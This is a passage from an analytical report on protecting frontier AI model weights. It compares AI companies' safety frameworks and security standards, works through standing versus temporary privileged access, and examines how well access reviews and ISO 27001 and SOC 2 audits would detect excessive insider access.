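Google DeepMind adopted the idea most directly. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with RAND's levels, starting at level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Level 2 allows the full development team access, so anyone who knows the scale can tell that this recommendation alone would not reduce the 40 engineers to 20.

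Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included minimising and monitoring access to weights among the measures for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on the company's own scale. It referred to RAND's report, SOC 2 and a NIST catalogue of controls as guidance to follow where appropriate. But ASL-3 security did not have to stop insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights. In the example, all 40 engineers would fall under that exception. Anthropic announced in the same month as the policy that access to its weights needed authorisation from two people, so its controls went further than the policy required.

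Anthropic has since restructured the policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company sets out its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and assesses dangers in Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes the first version with this structure, explains that Anthropic promised to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The promise covers security controls, but outsiders can't learn from it how many people can reach the weights or how long their access lasts.

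Such frameworks are easier to change than a standard or a law. A company that finds a limit inconvenient can loosen it by publishing a new version, although it may have to explain the change to customers and regulators. But it can also tighten the framework within weeks, while the six-monthly review in PCI DSS took three years to become mandatory.

### The cost to research

Strict access rules can slow down safety research as well as work on making models more capable. RAND concedes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, needs full access to the weights and so doesn't fit the level 3 interfaces. Researchers could still use it on an isolated network, but this costs more and is hard to extend to many people. Some of the experts considered output limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they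 did little for security and would seriously harm legitimate work.

Some of the measures take much less staff time. Suppose each of the 40 engineers requests access twice a week and loses ten minutes each time. The company loses about 13 hours a week, plus the approvers' time, compared with the 120 hours its engineers spend working with the weights. That seems a modest loss for a model that cost $78 million to train. Researchers lose much more time if they have to rewrite their tools or travel to a secure room for every experiment.

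The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about insights mostly agreed that strict security was expensive but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the disruption at a particular company. For weights, that depends on how dangerous the model is. If it can do little that a freely available model can't, the 40 engineers could reasonably keep more convenient access. A company that has published a model's weights has no reason to guard its own copies against theft.

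### Whether anyone can test the rules

Rules for access to model weights have no agreed test procedures comparable to those in PCI DSS. RAND says that deciding which real systems meet its security levels is difficult and even controversial. A later RAND report examines how the US government and AI developers could strengthen the industry's security practices.

This objection is stronger for some measures than for others. An auditor would need little judgment to count the people who may copy the weights and compare the number with 20, look for the approvals behind each copy, or try to send too much data out of a server. Deciding whether a piece of software makes copying difficult enough would be much harder. Level 3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely, and competent testers could disagree about whether a system has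 them.

An auditor also couldn't easily confirm that a company at level 4 would withstand an attack by a state. Some of the experts believed that the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A level 4 certificate would therefore be better evidence that a company had put certain measures in place than that a foreign state couldn't take its model.

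Rules for weights could also become outdated quickly. The limit on output works because leading models are very large, and RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A ten-gigabyte model would fit within ten months of one researcher's quota, so the company would have to rely much more on controlling who has access and who approves it.

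## Periodic review or temporary elevation: how far the frameworks differ

All four general frameworks require someone to authorise privileged access before an engineer receives it. They differ more in how soon the company must review that access. In the table, "guidance" means ISO 27002, SOC 2's points of focus and the advice printed beside the PCI DSS requirements, none of which is binding. IG3 is the most demanding of CIS's three implementation groups.

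| | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 | CIS Controls | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on granting | Restrict and manage, under the company's own policy | Authorise users first; consider least privilege | Follow a documented process | Grant by job and least privilege, with approval |
| Review interval | Company decides | "Periodic", in guidance only | Accounts quarterly; rights yearly, in IG3 only | Six months for user accounts; company decides for system accounts |
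| Inactivity limit | No figure | No figure | 45 days | 90 days |
| Time limit on use | Guidance only | None | None | For outside firms' remote access and for shared and system accounts; otherwise guidance only |
| Second approver | Guidance suggests separating request and approval | Guidance suggests the owner's approval | None | Authorised staff approve the right, but not each use |
| Does the text bind? | One sentence per control does | The criteria do | Only where a law or contract says so | Yes, for systems that handle card data or connect to them |

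Even if an AI company followed all four frameworks, applied every CIS safeguard and extended the PCI DSS rules to its model weights, its 40 engineers might still keep standing access as long as the company could show that their jobs required it.

PCI DSS is stricter with visitors than with employed administrators, whose rights on systems that hold card data need no expiry date. It requires companies to escort visitors wherever card data is present, give them a badge that expires, and take the badge back when they leave.

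Other bodies have written rules for administrators that put an expiry on privileged access or require a second approver. The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2*, which maps the ISO control to similar ones elsewhere, lists a rule from Australia's Essential Eight that organisations use just-in-time administration for systems and applications. It also lists an Australian rule on disabling privileged access after 12 months and a NIST rule on dual authorisation for sensitive operations. The bodies behind the four frameworks have mostly left expiry and second approval to the company.

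### Account-hours and risk

With standing access, the 40 accounts hold the right for 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 account-hours a year. If each engineer instead elevated once a week for two hours, the total would be 40 × 52 × 2 = 4,160 account-hours, or about 1.2% of the standing total. Two elevations a week, as in the SOC 2 example, would double the share to 2.4%.

*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) defines the "attack window" as the time privileges are active and the "attack surface" as everyone and everything with privileged access. Temporary elevation shortens the window by about 99% but hardly changes the surface, because the same 40 people can still obtain privileged access.

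The risk of theft falls by less than 99%, because an intruder who controls an engineer's computer can wait for the next elevation. If the engineer elevates at the same time every week, an intruder who gains control at a random moment and keeps it for one hour has a 1.8% chance of overlapping with the elevation. The chance rises to about 15% with a day of control and 100% with a week. If half of all intruders lost the account within an hour and the other half kept it for a week, temporary elevation would cut the number who reach the weights by about 49%.

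A single temporary elevation may give an intruder enough time to steal a model. Copying a one-terabyte model in two hours takes a connection of about 1.1 gigabits per second, which is ordinary between servers in a data centre. A company that doesn't limit how much data leaves the storage can't rely on the elevation expiring before the copy is finished.

The intruder can also request an elevation, which is enough if the system approves requests automatically. If a second engineer has to approve, the intruder needs a plausible reason and may be able to copy the wording from the first engineer's earlier requests. This is even easier for a bribed engineer, who can copy the files during an elevation requested for genuine work.

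Temporary elevation protects best against logins that work only briefly and against accidents, because a faulty script can't delete files that its account has no right to touch. It also helps with engineers who have stopped working with the weights. They have no reason to ask for access, so they don't have it, even if they are still on the list of people who may ask.

### How long an unneeded right survives

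Reviews address a different problem, that of engineers who change teams and keep their old access. Let T be the number of months between reviews, and p the probability that a review catches a given unneeded right. An engineer may change teams at any point between two reviews, so the next review comes T/2 months later on average. Catching the right takes an average of 1/p reviews, which means 1/p − 1 intervals after the first review. The engineer therefore keeps the right for an average of T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2) months.

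| Time between reviews | Average survival if reviews catch everything (p = 1) | Average survival if they catch half (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |

Reviewing twice as often halves the average time an unneeded right remains in place, but catching every such right instead of half cuts that time to a third. Careful managers who review every six months, as PCI DSS requires, therefore remove unneeded rights sooner on average than managers who review every quarter and miss half of them. A standards body can easily set the review interval, T, but has much less influence over p, the chance that a review catches an unneeded right, because p depends on what managers know and how much attention they pay.

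The formula assumes that each review has the same chance of catching an unneeded right, even if earlier reviews missed it. But a manager who doesn't recognise an unneeded right in March will probably not recognise it in June either. If half of the unneeded rights were obvious and the other half impossible to spot, p would average 0.5 at the first review, but the hidden half would remain until the engineer left the company.

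### What reviewers catch

The best evidence on p from a real company is discouraging, though hard to interpret. In *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) studied one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. In that review, 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 permissions, an average of 84 each. They kept 93.9%, removed 1.2% and made no decision on the rest.

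A low removal rate could mean that most of the permissions were right. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten German specialists, each with at least five years' experience, how many permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. Their average answer was 22.8%. If that were true of the European company, its reviewers would have caught about one excessive permission in 20. With p at 0.05, even quarterly reviews would leave an unneeded right in place for almost five years on average.

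That estimate is uncertain because the specialists were not describing this company, which may have removed excessive permissions in earlier quarters. If only 2% of its permissions had been excessive, the same 1.2% would mean that reviewers caught 60% of the excessive ones.

Groll and colleagues found firmer evidence that some of the approvals were wrong. They trained a separate model on each reviewer's decisions and used the models to look for approvals that other reviewers would probably not have given. The method flagged 33 approvals among 36,181 decisions about one large application, and checks with experts from the companies involved showed that 30 were mistakes. Two of the employees concerned had left the company. Their manager knew and removed their permissions, but a system administrator who hadn't heard kept four of their permissions. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong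 button or decided in a hurry. The researchers had set the method to flag only the clearest cases, so the 30 mistakes are not an estimate of the total.

People do much better in a controlled test, where the right answers are known. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, a fictitious marketing department with 160 permissions, half of them excessive. A one-page description of the teams contained everything needed to decide correctly. The 34 participants who saw no preselected answer removed roughly a tenth of the permissions that staff needed, and 21% of the permissions they kept were excessive. This means they caught about three-quarters of the excessive permissions. At that rate, an unneeded right would last about two and a half months under quarterly reviews.

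The students kept too many access rights, and real reviewers probably do worse because they face difficulties the students did not. A director who reviews 40 engineers has no list of what each of them needs. If the director removes a necessary right, the engineer complains within the hour, but nobody notices a wrong approval, and everyone who approved it earlier shares the blame.

More frequent reviews may also make reviewers less careful. The specialists and earlier research both describe managers who see reviews as somebody else's job and resent being asked so often. When one company made reviewers write a note for each permission, one reviewer filled every field with question marks. If moving from six-monthly to quarterly reviews lowered the chance that a review removes an unneeded right from 0.6 to 0.3, the average unneeded right would last 8.5 months instead of 7, despite twice as many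 reviews.

Better software seems to speed up reviews more than it improves their accuracy. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, tested a new review interface against two commercial ones with 340 participants. It made reviews more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another. Baumer and colleagues tried preselecting "keep" or "remove" for every permission. Participants finished faster with either, and removed more permissions when "remove" was preselected, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. Several of the researchers behind the 2021 and 2024 studies work for Nexis, which sells review software, so they have some interest in finding that reviewers need help.

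### Unused permissions in cloud accounts

Reviewers have an even harder task with the accounts that programs use. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. They used the source code to determine which permissions each application needed, then compared these with the ones its developers had granted. In 47.7% of the applications, developers had granted more permissions than needed. The average application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

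Much of the gap comes from wildcards, which are entries that grant many actions at once. A single line can give a program all 106 actions in Amazon's S3 storage service when it needs only one or two. In 18.8% of the applications, an attacker could use some of the unneeded permissions to gain further rights. These were public projects, and an AI company may well be more careful with the storage that holds its weights. But its developers have the same reason to use wildcards, because the program works immediately and nobody has to find out which permissions it needs.

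If a server that loads the weights has wildcard permissions for the storage service, it could also delete the weights or change who else may read them. A reviewer who sees "model server: storage access" on a list would probably approve it, since the server does need storage access.

Permissions can also grow without anyone at the company changing them, because many companies use ready-made policies that their cloud provider writes and updates. A review of the company's own changes would not reveal such an increase. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS accidentally added the right to read stored files to a support policy meant to give access only to metadata.

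A periodic review can also miss privileges that an account holds only at certain times. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, followed non-human accounts in one large organisation's Azure environment and found that they repeatedly returned to the same sets of permissions. Some of these cycles involved persistent escalation that a check at a single point in time doesn't reveal. For example, an account that gains extra rights for every software update and loses them afterwards may look harmless on the day of the review.

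Usage records can make up for some of what reviewers don't know. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes IAM Access Analyzer, an Amazon tool that shows when somebody last used each policy and can draft a narrower one from recent activity. A company could use these records to extend the 45-day limit in the CIS Controls from whole accounts to individual rights. The engineer who changed teams would then lose access to the weights after a month and a half, about as soon as under perfect quarterly reviews, without a manager having to notice anything. But the drafted policies can be too strict. An engineer who restores damaged files once a year would lose the right to do so long before the next repair.

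### Temporary elevation in practice

Evidence on temporary elevation is much thinner, and most of it comes from companies that sell tools for it. CyberArk's *New Study* reports a November 2025 survey of 500 US workers in access management and infrastructure jobs. Only 1% said their organisation had fully implemented just-in-time access, and 91% said at least half of its privileged access was always on. CyberArk sells just-in-time access, so it benefits if companies feel they are behind. Full implementation is also a demanding measure, since a company that used elevation everywhere except on a few old systems might not count. The 91% figure is harder to discount, and suggests that standing access is still normal.

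There seem to be no published experiments on approval fatigue, the tendency of people who receive many requests to stop reading them, but the conditions for it are present. If each of the 40 engineers requests elevation once a week, that makes 2,080 requests a year, or about two every working day for each of four team leaders sharing the work. If an intruder sends one of those requests, a colleague who approves everything without looking is right 99.95% of the time and gets no warning before the one mistake.

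Approvers have some advantages over reviewers. The students in the review experiment made 160 decisions in an average of 22 minutes, or about eight seconds each. A colleague asked to approve a single request to repair a damaged file may know whether any file is damaged, and can ask. Nobody appears to have measured how often colleagues do ask.

Figures on delays during outages are missing too. The extra downtime depends mainly on how quickly an approver answers at night. If that takes 15 minutes and the service fails on six nights a year, customers lose another hour and a half of service. Many AI companies could accept that, but a customer that relies on the service around the clock might not.

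Automatic approval avoids both the delay and the fatigue. CrowdStrike, another vendor, describes a Fortune 50 company whose existing software and in-house tools could neither automate decisions nor revoke privileges quickly enough to eliminate standing access. The company began a trial of CrowdStrike's technology, which grants access to live AWS systems based on who is asking and what is happening in the business at the time. CrowdStrike presents the case as a success story, so it is weak evidence of how often such a system lets the wrong person in. An intruder using the on-call engineer's account during a real incident would look much like a legitimate user.

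### The case for keeping some standing access

The case for standing access is strongest for people who use it most of the day. An engineer who works with the weight files for 30 hours a week would need 15 two-hour elevations a week, or 780 a year. The account would still have access for 18% of the week, mostly during the hours when an intruder's activity would blend in with the engineer's own. Ten such engineers would make 7,800 requests a year, almost four times as many as all 40 in the earlier calculation. Their colleagues would soon approve requests without reading them, including the few that deserve attention. Removing standing access from the heaviest users could therefore make approval less effective for everyone.

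Engineers who can't get access when they need it may also work around the rules. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, starts by observing that the people who decide on security often don't see such problems. In CyberArk's survey, 63% admitted that employees bypass controls to move faster, although the figure covers controls in general. If engineers work around the rules by making an extra copy of the weights, access reviews won't include that copy.

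Finally, the system that grants temporary elevation can fail. If it depends on the same network as a service that has broken down, engineers may be locked out when they need to repair that service, unless the company keeps a separate emergency account.

Opponents of standing access reply that it causes too many breaches to keep for convenience. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) calls it "catastrophically unsuited" to the cloud and cites a Cloud Security Alliance review of well-known incidents, in which failures of identity and access management were the most frequent threat. But that category covers more than standing access, so the review doesn't show how many of those incidents temporary elevation would have prevented.

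A company can have somebody ready at all times without giving 40 people permanent rights by putting one engineer on duty each week, with access that starts and ends with the shift. That engineer could begin a repair at three in the morning without asking anyone, and an intruder could use the on-duty access only by getting into that engineer's account during that week. The rota would use 8,760 account-hours a year. Together with the 4,160 hours of ordinary elevations, the total would be 12,920, or 3.7% of the hours if all 40 people had standing access.

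Heavy users could request access once each morning for eight hours. This would cut their requests from 780 to about 260 a year. Each access window would be longer, but a stolen login would still be useless at night and at weekends. The company could also let heavy users keep permanent access to the tools they use to run experiments and require elevation only to open or copy the files. Most of them would then probably have no reason to keep a private copy.

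The reply doesn't work for the servers that load the weights, since no colleague can sensibly approve every restart. The company can instead limit each server to reading one model's files, with no other access to the storage. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, applications with a single policy for all their functions had an overprivilege ratio of about 96, compared with 3.6 for those with a separate policy for each function. Writing separate policies takes developers more time, but it doesn't delay repairs at night.

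## Whether model weights fall inside the certified scope

An audit checks who has access to model weights only if the weights are in its scope. If the storage that the 40 engineers can read is out of scope, the auditor won't apply the framework's access requirements to the weights, whether those call for yearly reviews or two-hour access.

The boundary can also separate two copies of the same weights. Suppose the AI company keeps one copy in research storage, where engineers train and study the model, and another in the production system that answers customers. Of the 40 engineers, 36 can read the research copy and eight can read the production copy; four can read both. An auditor whose scope is the production system would correctly find eight people with access. The audit would not cover the other 32, although a thief who stole one of their logins could take the same model.

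### How companies draw the boundary

Under ISO 27001, the company defines the scope and the certification body states it on the certificate. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024), which Google held until May 2024, has a scope "limited to Enterprise Customers". It covers common infrastructure and supporting systems for "selected production infrastructure" at more than 100 data centres, along with offices from Accra to Zurich. A system at one of these sites isn't automatically in scope. For example, a research system at Google's London offices, which are listed, would be covered only if it belonged to or supported the selected infrastructure. The certificate refers to an internal Google manual for the exact limits, so the certificate alone isn't enough to determine them.

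A large company may hold several ISO 27001 certificates. EY CertifyPoint (2025) certified Google's advertising products separately, again only for enterprise customers. A claim that Google is ISO 27001 certified is therefore unclear unless it specifies which certificate.

In a SOC 2 examination, the company's description of its system sets the boundary, and that description is usually based on a service that customers buy. The company can't easily leave out infrastructure that the service depends on, because the accountant also gives an opinion on the description. A training cluster is much easier to leave out, because customers could keep using the current model for months without it.

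Companies have the least freedom to choose what is certified under PCI DSS. They can keep card data on fewer systems, but they can't exclude a system that the standard covers. Model weights are therefore in scope only if the company stores them on a covered system.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI gives the most detail of the specialist AI companies. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated 28 July, lists eight business products against SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a standard on managing privacy. The matrix shows ticks for all three against six products, including the API, which other firms use to build on OpenAI's models, and the coding assistant Codex. ChatGPT Business has two ticks, as does Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents. OpenAI also lists two products for government customers under FedRAMP Low and Moderate, which are less demanding than the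 FedRAMP High controls in RAND's level 4.

The matrix doesn't quite match a sentence on OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page that ties the company's ISO 27001 certificate to the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. A hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare would find the product ticked in the matrix but not mentioned in that sentence. One page may be older than the other. The hospital would have to read the certificate to be sure.

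Google Cloud (2026) also lists the audits that apply to each service, in a table last updated on 16 July. Anthropic and the French company Mistral each list theirs on a short help page. SpaceXAI, better known as xAI, mentions SOC 2 on the page where it sells its Grok models to businesses. This report's table shows what these companies list, and a company may hold certificates that it doesn't mention on those pages.

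| Company | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu; at least three more products in the matrix | API and business versions of ChatGPT, Type 2 | Only the parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments |
| Anthropic | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | The same products, Types 1 and 2 | Not listed |
| Google Cloud | Gemini app, Generative AI on Vertex AI and many other services | The same services | Many cloud services, but not Generative AI on Vertex AI |
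| Mistral | Listed without a scope | Type 2, listed without a scope | Not listed |
| SpaceXAI | Not listed | Business and enterprise plans for Grok, Types 1 and 2 | Not listed |

Microsoft's scope was broader in one respect, because it included developing services as well as operating them. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), which ran until June 2026, covered Azure and other Microsoft online services. Developing a service could include training the model behind it, or it could mean only writing the service's software.

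None of these companies' lists cites the CIS Controls. Google Cloud has 14 entries for Gemini for Google Cloud, an assistant for its cloud customers, including a German cloud standard and three kinds of SOC report, but not the Controls. PCI DSS is also among the entries, although Google's July table has no PCI DSS tick for the same product. Companies may gain little from advertising the Controls, since those that follow them normally assess themselves.

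OpenAI does advertise one self-assessment, however. It reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has evaluated its business products at Level 1 of the alliance's STAR registry, where a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) has marked OpenAI's entry, last renewed in June 2025, as deprecated because the company didn't update it in time, but adds that this doesn't necessarily indicate non-compliance.

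### Excluded, not mentioned or confidential

In their public statements of what their ISO 27001 certifications and SOC 2 reports cover, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention the clusters that train their models or the storage that holds the weights. This doesn't prove that the companies have excluded those systems.

A company excludes a system when it puts the system outside the certified boundary, either by name or through wording that limits the scope. Google's 2024 certificate comes closest to doing this, because a research system would be outside the boundary unless it counted as production infrastructure or supported it. OpenAI's matrix is less clear. A blank cell means "not in scope or not applicable", but the matrix lists products, so training clusters have no row.

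Some of the missing information may be in documents that companies share only with customers. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers logged-in users its latest SOC 2 report, which covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 2025 to June 2026. Anthropic and Mistral provide their documents on request. A customer may learn from the system description in such a report whether the storage for weights is included, but will often have agreed to keep the contents confidential, so the public may be unable to find out.

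OpenAI is more open with its ISO documents. It says anyone can view its ISO 27001 certificate on the portal, where it also lists a Statement of Applicability. Its summary of the certificate mentions no research systems. The Statement of Applicability is unlikely to add much about scope, since its purpose is to list controls and the reasons for them. For example, EY CertifyPoint records on Google's 2024 certificate that all 93 controls in Annex A apply. These include the control on privileged access, but that control would not cover a research cluster outside the certified boundary.

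The lack of any mention is still weak evidence that training systems are outside the certified scope. A company that had paid for an independent audit of its weight storage would have good reason to tell regulators and the public. But these pages are mainly for buyers who want to know about their own data, and a security team might prefer not to publish which systems hold the weights.

### The copies that serve customers

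Product audits probably do reach some copies of the weights, since the servers that run a product have to load them.

The best public evidence that Anthropic's model weights are in scope comes from the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a document for state agencies that buy cloud services. According to its service description, all processing for the Claude API takes place within Anthropic's production environment, which has had a SOC 2 Type 2 assessment. If that is right, the weights of every Claude model on the API are inside the assessed environment, at least while the servers are using them. The description is very short and probably comes from Anthropic, so it is better evidence of where the models run than of what the accountant examined there. OpenAI similarly says an independent auditor has evaluated the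 infrastructure that supports its API and business products.

How much this helps depends on where the servers get the weights. If the company in the example has its production servers fetch the files from research storage every time they start, the product depends on that storage, and an accountant could reasonably ask about all 40 engineers. If the company instead copies each finished model into separate production storage, it can leave the research storage outside the audit boundary, so that only the eight engineers with access to the production copy are inside. Copying is also usually safer, because a researcher's mistake can't break the product.

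An audit of company-wide systems can provide evidence about storage outside its scope. In the security measures it promises to business customers, OpenAI (2024) says that employees need multi-factor authentication to log in to its identity provider, the system that confirms who they are, and that it promptly revokes access when they leave. If research storage uses the same identity provider, an auditor who confirms these measures also learns something about the research copy. For example, an engineer who resigns should lose access to both copies when the company closes the account.

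Testing the identity provider is useful but limited. An identity provider establishes who is logging in, while permissions on the storage usually determine which files that person can open. If an engineer's project ended two years ago but nobody removed their permission to read the research copy of the weights, they can still log in with multi-factor authentication and read it for as long as they work at the company. An auditor could test the identity provider thoroughly without seeing that permission.

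A cloud host's audit can similarly cover the service where the weights are stored. Google lists Cloud Storage, which can hold files of any kind, as in scope for ISO 27001, SOC 2 and PCI DSS. If an AI company keeps its research copy of the weights there, Google's audits cover how Google's staff run the service, but not how the AI company decides which of its engineers can open the files. Google also lists its Privileged Access Manager, a tool for granting temporary access, as in scope for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but this doesn't mean that a particular customer uses it.

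### Research copies and unreleased models

The argument from production copies doesn't work for a model that no customer can use. While a company trains a model, it saves the weights at intervals so that it can resume after a failure, and for weeks or months these saved files may be the only copies. They don't belong to any product yet, so if the company drew its scope around its products, the scope would cover them only through shared systems such as the identity provider.

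Legislators have worried most about these unreleased weights. Both the EU code's rules on access and California's requirement to describe protections concern them. A company could therefore hold certificates for every product it sells while its unreleased weights remain outside the certified scope.

Good security practice can widen this gap. OpenAI promises customers that it separates production from non-production environments and gives credentials for the services environment only to employees whose jobs involve supporting the services. A company that follows these rules has to give its researchers access to weights somewhere else. In the example, the company could cut the number of people with access to the production copy from eight to four by moving four engineers' work to the research storage. The SOC 2 report would look better, but all 40 engineers could still copy the weights.

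OpenAI described how it protects unreleased weights in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary submission to an OECD scheme. It said that it gives access only to people whose roles require it, and that it supports these limits with "secure research environments" and a programme to detect insider threats. It described its security practices as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and SOC 2, among other frameworks.

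A company can align its practices with a standard without having an outside auditor check them, so this answer doesn't show that the research environments are inside the certified scope. It is also the company's own statement, and "roles require it" could describe 20 people or 400. OpenAI added that an independent third party audits its security measures at least once a year. That audit may well cover the research environments, but OpenAI didn't say whether it does. The company published the answer in April 2025, and its certified scope could have changed since.

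Even if an accountant included the research storage, the promises under examination might have little to do with the weights. OpenAI promises business customers an approval process for requests to access services that store "Customer Data". It also promises "periodic" audits of whether employees' access suits their roles, but the document containing these promises is, as a whole, about delivering a service and protecting what customers put into it.

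OpenAI asks for more from its own suppliers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires them to audit access to systems that hold OpenAI's data at least quarterly, revoke credentials within one business day of a transfer or departure, and log every privileged action under a named person's identity. Suppliers may use administrator accounts only when technically necessary and under approved procedures. They also need a yearly independent audit, such as SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO 27001.

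"OpenAI Data" in that document means any information a supplier receives from OpenAI in connection with its work, so it would include weights if a supplier stored them under these terms. A cloud host large enough to store them may have negotiated different terms, and OpenAI may hold its own staff to stricter rules than it publishes. Still, the comparison shows that a company can write a specific access commitment, with a minimum interval, when it wants one from another party.

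The public evidence supports only the conclusion that the production copies of models sold by OpenAI and Anthropic are probably in an audited environment. Nothing these companies have published about their ISO 27001 and SOC 2 scopes is a good reason to assume the same of research copies or unreleased models. Companies choose their scope, however, and can extend it without any change to the standards. An AI company could include its training clusters in its ISO 27001 scope, or describe its weight storage as part of the system in its SOC 2 report. Some may already have done so in documents they don't publish.

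### ISO 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, which companies often list beside ISO 27001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage the risks of developing or using AI. It covers topics that an information security audit may not, such as how a company tests its models and what it tells users about them. Anthropic obtained its certificate from Schellman in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), but the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't give its scope. OpenAI was still reviewing the standard in April 2025, and now describes a management system that covers its consumer and business AI "products and models" and its role as a producer of AI. That scope is wider than the one for its ISO 27001 certificate and could include the teams that train models. But ISO 42001 doesn't appear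 to set any rule on privileged access, and according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, it doesn't mandate specific AI controls. A company could therefore probably hold this certificate with its research teams in scope while all 40 engineers kept permanent access to the weights.

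## Whether an audit would detect excessive standing access

If the AI company includes its research storage in the audit's scope, an auditor can ask about all 40 engineers who can read the weights there. Suppose three of them are the engineers whose project ended two years ago, and the other 37 still work with the weights for about three hours a week but have permanent access. A careful auditor has a fair chance of noticing the three, but would probably find nothing wrong with the other 37 having access, because their managers approved it and a director confirms it every quarter.

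### The ISO 27001 audit

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. The important documents for the weights are the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the access-control policy. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents describe. The auditor might ask the storage's owner for the current list of permissions, pick ten of the 40 engineers, and request the approval for each one's access and the records of the latest review.

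If the auditor picks those ten at random, there is a 41% chance that none of the three engineers from the old project is among them. Even if one is, that engineer's file contains a manager's approval and a series of reviews that confirmed it. To notice that the access is no longer needed, the auditor has to ask what the engineer works on now.

The yearly surveillance audits between the first audit and the three-year renewal don't have to cover the whole management system. The auditor follows up on earlier failures each time but may not look closely at privileged access every year.

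The auditor records a nonconformity when the company fails to meet a requirement of ISO 27001 or of its own policy. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended, and otherwise minor. If nobody knew who could read the weights, that would probably be major, while one missed quarterly review would usually be minor. The company has to correct any major nonconformity, and the auditor has to verify the correction, before a certificate can be issued. For a minor one, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate doesn't list nonconformities, so outsiders can't tell from it how many the auditor found.

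An auditor who thinks 40 people is too many can challenge the risk assessment. If the assessment is reasonable and the risk owner has accepted the remaining risk, the auditor can do little more than note an opportunity for improvement, which the company is free to ignore.

### Sampling in a SOC 2 examination

For a Type 2 report, which covers a period of months, the accountant typically asks for a list of everyone who gained access during the period, a list of staff who joined, moved or left, the current permissions and the access review records. The accountant then tests a sample. The AICPA leaves the sample size to professional judgment, and 25 is common for a control that staff carry out many times a year.

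Suppose managers granted access to the company's systems 200 times during the period and five of those grants lacked approval. If the accountant draws 25, the other 175 go unexamined. The chance that the first unapproved grant is among them is 175 in 200. If it is, the chance for the second is 174 in 199, and so on. The chance of missing all five is therefore:

(175/200) × (174/199) × (173/198) × (172/197) × (171/196) ≈ 0.51

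The accountant would miss every unapproved grant about 51% of the time. A sample of 50 would cut that to 23% and a sample of 100 to 3%. If 20 of the 200 grants lacked approval, the accountant would miss them all only 6% of the time with the original sample of 25. A sample of that size is therefore likely to reveal a control that fails often, but the accountant could easily miss one that fails occasionally.

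The result also depends on which list the accountant samples from. Most of the 40 engineers probably got their access before the period began, so their approvals aren't among the 200. If six of the 200 grants were for the weight storage, there is a 44% chance that a random sample of 25 would include none of them. The accountant can draw a separate sample for that storage, but has to know that the weights are important.

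A sample drawn from a list of recorded access requests also can't include an account that an administrator added directly to the storage for their own use without a request. The accountant would find that account only by starting from the storage's permissions and looking for the matching request.

Software can remove much of the uncertainty in sampling. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants can use compliance tools to pull evidence automatically from a client's systems, where clients once sent dozens of screenshots. An accountant could then compare all 200 grants with their approvals and find all five faults.

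### Why 40 approved grants are not an exception

Even if the accountant checked every grant instead of a sample, they would only gather more evidence that the control works. They would not report the access of the 37 engineers who currently work with the weights as an exception, because the manager's approval and the quarterly review both worked as the company described.

The accountant also judges the design of the controls, but most accountants would probably accept a design that includes approval, removal and regular review.

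The number of exceptions is also a poor measure of exposure. If five engineers at one company held unapproved permanent access for six months, they would have had almost 22,000 hours of access in total. At the company in the SOC 2 example, engineers make 2,080 requests in six months for two hours of access each. If 20 of those requests lacked approval, the unapproved access would total 40 hours. An accountant who found every fault would report five exceptions for the first company and 20 for the second.

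The table compares likely findings under three frameworks. The PCI DSS column assumes that the storage held card data.

| What the auditor finds | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
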